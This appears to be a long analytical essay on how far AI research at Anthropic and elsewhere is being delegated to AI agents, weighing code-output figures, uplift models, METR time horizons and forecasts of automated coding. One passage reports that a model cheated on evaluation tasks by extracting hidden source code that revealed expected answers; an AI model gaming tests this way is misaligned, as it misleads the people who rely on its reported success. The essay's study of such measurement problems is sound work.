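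In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 but rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline. Anthropic also warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

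Engineers also seem to step in less often. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two or three days. However, Claude is again the judge, and it counts a session as a success only if no corrections were needed. The measured success rate could therefore rise if staff stopped looking for mistakes and so stopped correcting them.

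Experiments with a fixed goal are much like coding tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These multiples depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't measure how much faster real training has become. The improvement between models is more informative, and it came on a task where a computer can score every attempt.

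The safety project went further because the agents proposed the hypotheses as well as testing them. Anthropic asked whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It scored the results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

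If the researchers worked normal hours, the agents had about ten times as long. More importantly, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Getting a high score was therefore easier to delegate than finding a method that would work elsewhere. The researcher with the clean text has the same problem if an agent raises the test score with a method that works only on small models.

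### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic's 64% figure comes closest to measuring research judgement. It is based on Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

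Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. With so few cases, the margin of error on the 64% is about eight percentage points.

The larger problem is that Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to have gone badly. If someone reviewed only the moves that lost a chess player the game, many weaker players would find improvements. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the test mainly to track models over time. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models did better only about 20% of the time.

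The two results allow a rough estimate of what would happen if researchers always followed the model. Let *w* be the share of decisions at which the researcher is going off course. The model then makes the better choice with probability

$$0.64\,w + 0.20\,(1-w)$$

This reaches one half only when *w* is about 0.68, so the model would match the researcher only if the researcher went wrong at about two decisions in three. If researchers go wrong at one decision in five, the model wins about 29% of the time. The estimate is crude because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% isn't specifically for Mythos Preview.

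The check gives some reassurance about the judge, because a Claude judge that simply favoured Claude's ideas would probably have preferred them more than 20% of the time. But the models only suggested a step, so nobody knows whether their ideas would have worked. The test supports using Claude for a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, but not letting Claude make the decision. Newer models may well do better.

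### What eight times the code is worth

Even if people keep making the decisions, delegating the code could speed up research a good deal. In July 2026 Kwa, first author of METR's paper on time horizons, tried to use Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output.

Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, for output that requires two inputs:

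$$Y = C^{\beta}\,N^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. The exponent *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor *M* and nothing else changes, output grows by *M* to the power *β*. With half of the time spent coding and eight times the code, uplift is

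$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

It is much less than eight because extra code is worth less without extra thought about what to do with it.

The assumption that coding takes up half of researchers' time is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable, and the uplift estimate depends heavily on it. Uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took up a third of their time and about 4.3 if it took up 70%.

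Researcher uplift is also larger than the speed-up in AI progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. If labour becomes 2.83 times as productive and computing power stays the same, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

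By the same formula, doubling the overall pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

### Why it barely matters how replaceable coding is

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other research work. A researcher short of ideas might be able to compensate by writing code to try everything, or code might be useless without ideas, as a left shoe is without a right one. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

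Surprisingly, *σ* hardly matters in Kwa's model if researchers divide their time sensibly and code output has grown eightfold.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Speed-up in coding itself | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers have little reason to write more of it. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for thinking. If code is a good replacement, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount. The smaller speed-up and the greater usefulness of each line roughly cancel out.

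The cancellation is so close partly by luck. Near *σ* = 1, a change in *σ* alters the logarithm of uplift by about

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when *M* is about 7.4, so at eight times the code, raising *σ* by one changes the estimate by only about 2%. At 20 times the code, it would change the estimate by more than a third. Kwa's method will therefore become less robust if code output keeps growing.

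Kwa's model also gives implausible results when the elasticity is very low. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software projects on GitHub. At that value, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast as before, and researchers would spend only 1.5% of their time on it. That estimate may not apply here, because it describes stages of software production rather than research. Much of Anthropic's extra code may also be worth less than the model assumes.

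### How the uplift could be below 2

In the simple version of the formula, uplift falls below 2 if useful code has grown less than fourfold. For that to happen, half of the new lines would have to be padding or waste.

Agents may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and estimates an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

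Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and 5.8 times a quarter later. The newer model didn't seem much wordier than the old one, so most of the increase probably came from more work.

Doing more isn't always useful, though. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to chart all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, neither of which they would have done by hand. Anthropic's merged code also includes code for its products, and a better menu in Claude Cowork may please customers without advancing research.

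Researchers may also spend their time badly. Kwa's model assumes that they divide it to produce the most research, but coding with an agent can be more fun than reading or thinking. Developers can also misjudge whether AI is saving them time, as METR's first trial showed.

Kwa still thinks uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and notes that the calculation assumes AI helps only with code. Others at METR disagree, including one who objects to concluding so much from a single number. This colleague suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that around half of what remains after adjusting for this might have very little value. Useful code would then have grown about 2.7-fold, which would mean an uplift of 1.6 and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. It is hard to choose between 1.3 and 1.77 with public data.

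Spending on agents is an even worse guide to research output than lines of code. Emberson found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling every month. If that continued for six months, their use would grow 64-fold. Their research output surely wouldn't grow that much, so agents running longer, trying more things or doing less valuable work must account for much of the increase.

### What staff and the company reported in the spring

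In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa's figure of 1.77 is roughly compatible with that. Anthropic added that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Claude was already writing most of the code by then, so this is fairly strong evidence that delegated coding does not quickly lead to delegated research.

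In a March poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent gave a higher estimate, reporting about four times the output with Mythos Preview that they would have had without AI. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 4 would require non-coding work to go twice as fast as well, since the square root of 8 × 2 is 4. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to define acceleration more precisely and favors having an outsider run the survey.

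In its May review, METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

METR's criticism doesn't imply that uplift was low. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that its models could *not* automate research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the argument inadequate. If such surveys can't show that researchers still do the important work themselves, they are also inadequate evidence that AI has taken it over.

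### METR's November assessment

In the autumn, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this estimate depends on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

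The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the released models could still believe in a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones make that belief hard to maintain.

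METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but it thought that factors other than AI had played a larger role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but both estimates are very uncertain and they describe different months, so the match may be chance.

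Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions. But Anthropic withheld the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, which matter more to the question of delegation than the benchmark scores do.

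### Could code alone produce a doubling?

The assessment gives a way to test whether agents at Anthropic now do more than code. If research is going faster than extra code could explain, something else must be speeding it up.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the speed-up in human work must be very large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms also depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up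 in labour might by now be about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

In Kwa's formula, uplift is the square root of the product *M* × *n*, where code output is *M* times as large and other work goes *n* times as fast. With eight times the code, other work would have to go about 1.5 times as fast to reach an uplift of 3.5, which is enough for a doubling on Greenblatt's weights. It would have to go 12.5 times as fast to reach an uplift of ten.

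The lower figure doesn't prove much, because growth in code output alone might explain it. Anthropic's eightfold increase in output was for the spring, and Kwa's simple extrapolation already gave more than tenfold by the end of June. By October, output might have reached the twelvefold increase that would produce an uplift of 3.5 with no other help. But code output would have to grow a hundredfold to produce an uplift of ten by itself, so if Cotra is right, agents are probably doing a lot of the designing and interpreting as well.

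The higher figure warrants caution because it depends on a chain of rough assumptions, and the staff reports that agree with it have the weaknesses METR identified in earlier surveys. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that progress had become easier partly for reasons unrelated to AI labour, such as gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. To that extent, a doubling requires less help from agents. An uplift between 3 and 10 seems plausible, and the lower end of that range requires little delegation beyond code.

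### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a formal test for when AI is accelerating its research enough to require extra precautions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. Anthropic could either have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part.

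In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. The version METR saw was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

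On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing describes where the research is heading rather than what that one model can do. But Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so readers can't judge the forecast.

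Meeting the threshold this way is also little evidence of who makes the decisions, because progress could double while people still chose every question and agents only answered them faster. To replace all of the researchers, agents would also have to choose the questions, and Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to that.

### A large part of research, and an early sign for some of the rest

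Coding is a large part of AI research, so delegating it is a form of research delegation. If researchers did spend half their time on it, agents have taken over much of what the job used to involve. A definition of delegation that requires agents to choose their own research questions would exclude most of the acceleration so far.

Delegated coding has a decent but short record as an early sign of delegated AI research. At Anthropic, agents first took over most of the code, then became very good at experiments with a fixed score, and by April 2026 had designed all the experiments in one project where people had written the scoring rules. The easier the work was to check, the earlier agents took it on. This suggests that agents will take over more experimental design wherever researchers can turn a question into a score, and that predictions of when coding will be automated are more useful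 for forecasting that part of research than the rest. However, the record comes from one company, and its best example is a project that Anthropic chose to publicise.

The amount of code people delegate to AI is a poor measure of how much they delegate choosing questions and deciding which results to trust. Code output per engineer can grow eightfold while people still make these decisions themselves, and the test of next steps suggests that in early 2026 they were usually right to do so. Anthropic thinks models may acquire this judgement as they acquired other skills, and its test shows improvement between models, but an increase in merged code wouldn't show whether they had acquired it.

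People could also lose much of their control while still making the decisions. If agents run ten times as many experiments and the same researcher has to judge them all, each result gets a tenth of the attention. The researcher still picks the next step, but relies increasingly on an agent's summary to do so. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

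## Do forecasts of automated engineering agree with what people delegate?

Most forecasts of automated engineering predict when AI will be able to do the work, which may be earlier or later than when people delegate it. Some researchers extend the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches a month or a year of human work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, models when an AI company could manage without its human programmers. Company leaders also name dates, usually without publishing their methods.

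### Extending METR's trend

To extrapolate time horizons, a forecaster plots each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and assumes that horizons keep doubling at the same rate. If the horizon is now *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster since 2024. If the seven-month trend continued, the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030.

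Later models improved faster than that trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimates about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November 2026 update found a doubling time of 3.6 months, with recent models such as GPT-6 Astra able to finish tasks of about a human work week. Going from 40 hours to a one-month horizon of 167 hours takes just over two doublings, or seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the original one. Even a return to the slower trend would therefore bring the one-month horizon forward to early 2028.

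People who follow these numbers closely have underestimated them. Cotra (2026) reviews a January 2026 forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. It predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon is near the top of Cotra's range. METR changed its tasks in between, so this isn't an exact test.

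The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, an error that large would shift a forecast date by only about four months, but it matters much more to someone deciding whether to hand over a ten-hour job today.

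A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had passed this easier range by early 2025, so it doesn't explain the rapid growth since then.

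### When models outgrow the test

In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or nearly ten months of progress at the recent pace.

The interval is so wide because the horizon is the point where the fitted curve falls to 50%, and METR can locate that point only with tasks the model often fails. The test METR (2026) introduced in January had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, a few lucky successes or bad estimates can change the result by many hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and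 colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Extrapolating from one such model can produce badly wrong forecasts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* inferred a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview from its scores on other benchmarks, which is above the top of METR's interval. It then calculated that if horizons doubled every month, they would pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The article presents this as unlikely, and the work-week figure is less than 1% of those 11,000 hours.

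Horizons are also far shorter at higher success rates. In METR's formula, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is

$$t_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which implies a *β* of about 0.53. Extending the same curve to 98% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR's formula isn't accurate that far out, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. METR notes that when mistakes are serious and hard to spot, some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, so an agent with a 14-hour horizon may not be fit to do even short tasks of that kind alone.

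What counts as success is sometimes unclear. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A user who checks only whether the tests pass could mistake this kind of cheating for success.

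The trend is also mostly about software. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour software horizon would mean a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for visual computer use. The November update also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rapid growth in software horizons is therefore weak evidence about when people could delegate most office work or the choice of research questions.

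### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, with numerical predictions. In the story, an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. That date hasn't arrived, but many of the earlier predictions are due.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the project's own review, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Time horizons at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters had intended to predict, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory they published, which contained an error.

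They consider the scenario's description of coding agents that work like employees, sometimes saving hours or days, fairly accurate. Contrary to the scenario's prediction, they did not find an especially large amount of work assigned through Slack or Teams. They have since raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75% of the scenario's, and in August to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder would become about 31, moving its arrival to around November 2027.

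The project now forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In setting the dates, the project assumes that companies go as fast as they technically can.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
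| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or how much the growth will speed up. METR noted in January that changing one assumption about acceleration could move the model's date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

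In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added forecasts from revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. If uplift is now *u*₀ and the part above 1 doubles every *D* months, then

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/D}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. His estimates of the current uplift and its growth rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

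In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers. This is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%.

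A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a model, and also to distrust the next date it predicts. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The methods in the November update predict a superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast of 2027 depends partly on which method is right.

### Amodei's 90%

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. The six months ended in September 2025 and the twelve in March 2026.

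The prediction was wrong about code in general. In October 2025, Amodei said it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies that Anthropic works with. Even at Anthropic, it holds only on the broader count that includes scripts and experimental code.

The twelve-month prediction also failed, even among developers who already used coding agents. In the *SWE-chat* data on such developers, the agent wrote nearly all the committed code in fewer than one in five sessions in February 2026. That share has since passed half. Amodei was therefore right about the direction but too early, by at least several months for his own company and by more for everyone else.

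But even a correct prediction would have been weak evidence about delegation, because an agent can write every line of code while a person chooses the approach and corrects each attempt.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal that is closer to delegation. It aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that month that the company had succeeded. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate. The company's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

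### Five hours and 42 minutes

The most common comparison between forecasts and use is misleading. In early 2026, the best model METR had tested had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that people were using only about a seventh of what the model could do.

| | Five-hour horizon | 42-minute turn |
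| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose time | A human expert's | The agent's |
| Which work | Test tasks with a 50% predicted success rate | The longest one in 1,000 real turns |
| Did it succeed? | Half the time | Unknown |
| Human help | None | Possible during the turn |

If an agent works *s* times as fast as a human expert, a 42-minute turn does 42 × *s* minutes' worth of human work. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes, so the two are equal when

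$$s = \frac{289}{42} \approx 6.9$$

METR describes agents as typically several times faster than people. If agents were seven times as fast, the longest turns would cover work that takes a person about five hours, and the gap would disappear. If they were three times as fast, the longest turns would cover about two hours of human work, or less if the agent spent part of the turn waiting for tests. Without knowing the speed, we can't tell from these two numbers whether people delegate less than the model can handle.

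### Are requests growing as fast as horizons?

The size of the tasks people request is a better comparison, because OpenAI's estimates for Codex also use human working time. The share of users who asked for at least one eight-hour job in a month rose from 2.1% to 25.6% between December 2025 and May 2026, doubling every 1.4 months. That rate can't continue, since two more doublings would take the share past 100%. It also depends on the cut-off, as the share of the same users who asked for at least an hour of work took five months to double.

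A forecaster could instead estimate how much larger the requests became. If the size of users' largest monthly requests follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two published shares for each month determine the whole curve. On this assumption, the median user's largest request rose from about 38 minutes of human work to two and a half hours.

| What grew | Period | Implied doubling time |
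| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Median Codex user's largest monthly request (rough estimate) | December 2025 to May 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Average estimated value of a Claude Code session | October 2025 to April 2026 | 17 months |

People's most ambitious requests may have grown even faster than time horizons, while their typical requests grew much more slowly. Part of the growth in the largest requests comes from heavier use. The gap also makes sense because most of a programmer's tasks are small, however capable the agent is. The largest requests are the best guide to how ambitious people have become, but the average is better for estimating how much of their work has changed.

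### Can agents do what researchers hand over?

The Codex figures record what people asked for, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how agents perform on work inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

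If agents finish about half of three-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is around three hours. METR's work-week figure is about 13 times as long.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Extending METR's measurements with scores from other benchmarks gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares the same models. METR didn't measure the longer horizons directly.

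Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. If an experienced researcher needs four hours for a task that takes a newcomer 12, a 13-fold gap falls to about fourfold. Researchers may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, which METR would remove from a test. The rest of the gap probably reflects real weaknesses in the models, because everyday research is messier than a benchmark and harder to score. Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee supports this.

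The success rate on work that people actually hand over is more useful for predicting delegation than a benchmark horizon. It would be more useful still if OpenAI published it regularly for a fixed mix of tasks. If the mix changed, the rate could fall just because researchers had started handing over harder tasks.

### What usage data would add to a forecast

People start delegating to agents some time after the agents become capable, and forecasters could use usage data to estimate that delay. Judging by Cursor's customers and the slow spread of Codex among lawyers outside OpenAI, a forecaster could reasonably assume a delay of a month or two for programmers and much longer for other professions.

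Usage data also reflect what people are willing to pay, whereas METR's horizons don't depend on price. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, or $5.75 million over 250 working days. An AI company may find that worthwhile for a top researcher, but few employers would spend as much on an ordinary programmer. People may keep doing work that agents can do until the agents cost less.

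Forecasters have begun to use some of this evidence. The AI Futures Project uses revenue, which reflects what customers pay for but not how closely they supervise it. Its November update also extrapolates a chart of how much of Anthropic's research and development is automated, which gives a date of late 2027. That chart comes closer to measuring delegation. METR has started estimating time savings from coding-agent transcripts, and has said that logs of how people prompt agents, wait for them and check their work would help convert time horizons into estimates of research speed. None of these forecasts seems to use turn lengths, permission settings or the size of requests.

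### Is delegation behind or ahead?

One reason to think delegation lags capability is that most people ask agents to do little. By November 2026, the best models could finish a work week of well-specified programming about half the time. Six months earlier, three-quarters of individual Codex users hadn't requested one day's work in a month, and most of those outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once. Use can also change quickly when people notice a better model. Early testers of Mythos Preview told Anthropic that they could "set and forget" tasks of many hours for the first time. Other people may have had similar tasks but never tried delegating them.

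On the other hand, people may already hand over more than agents can reliably do. Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about an hour 80% of the time, yet a few months after its release, a quarter of Codex users were asking for eight hours of work or more. Codex used different models, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. In real research at OpenAI, agents failed or needed help more than half the time even on tasks of two to four hours.

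It can be reasonable to ask an agent for more than it can reliably do. In the GDPval study, trying the AI first could save time even if it failed more often than not. A person can therefore sensibly request an eight-hour job with even odds of success if they read the whole result. Without that review, they need an agent that almost never fails, and the evidence suggests that agents are far from that on day-long work.

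People therefore probably delegate too little of the short, routine work that agents do well, and check too little of the long work. Forecasts based on the 50% horizon can help predict when larger requests will become worthwhile, but not when people can safely stop checking. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, but its January test had only 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.
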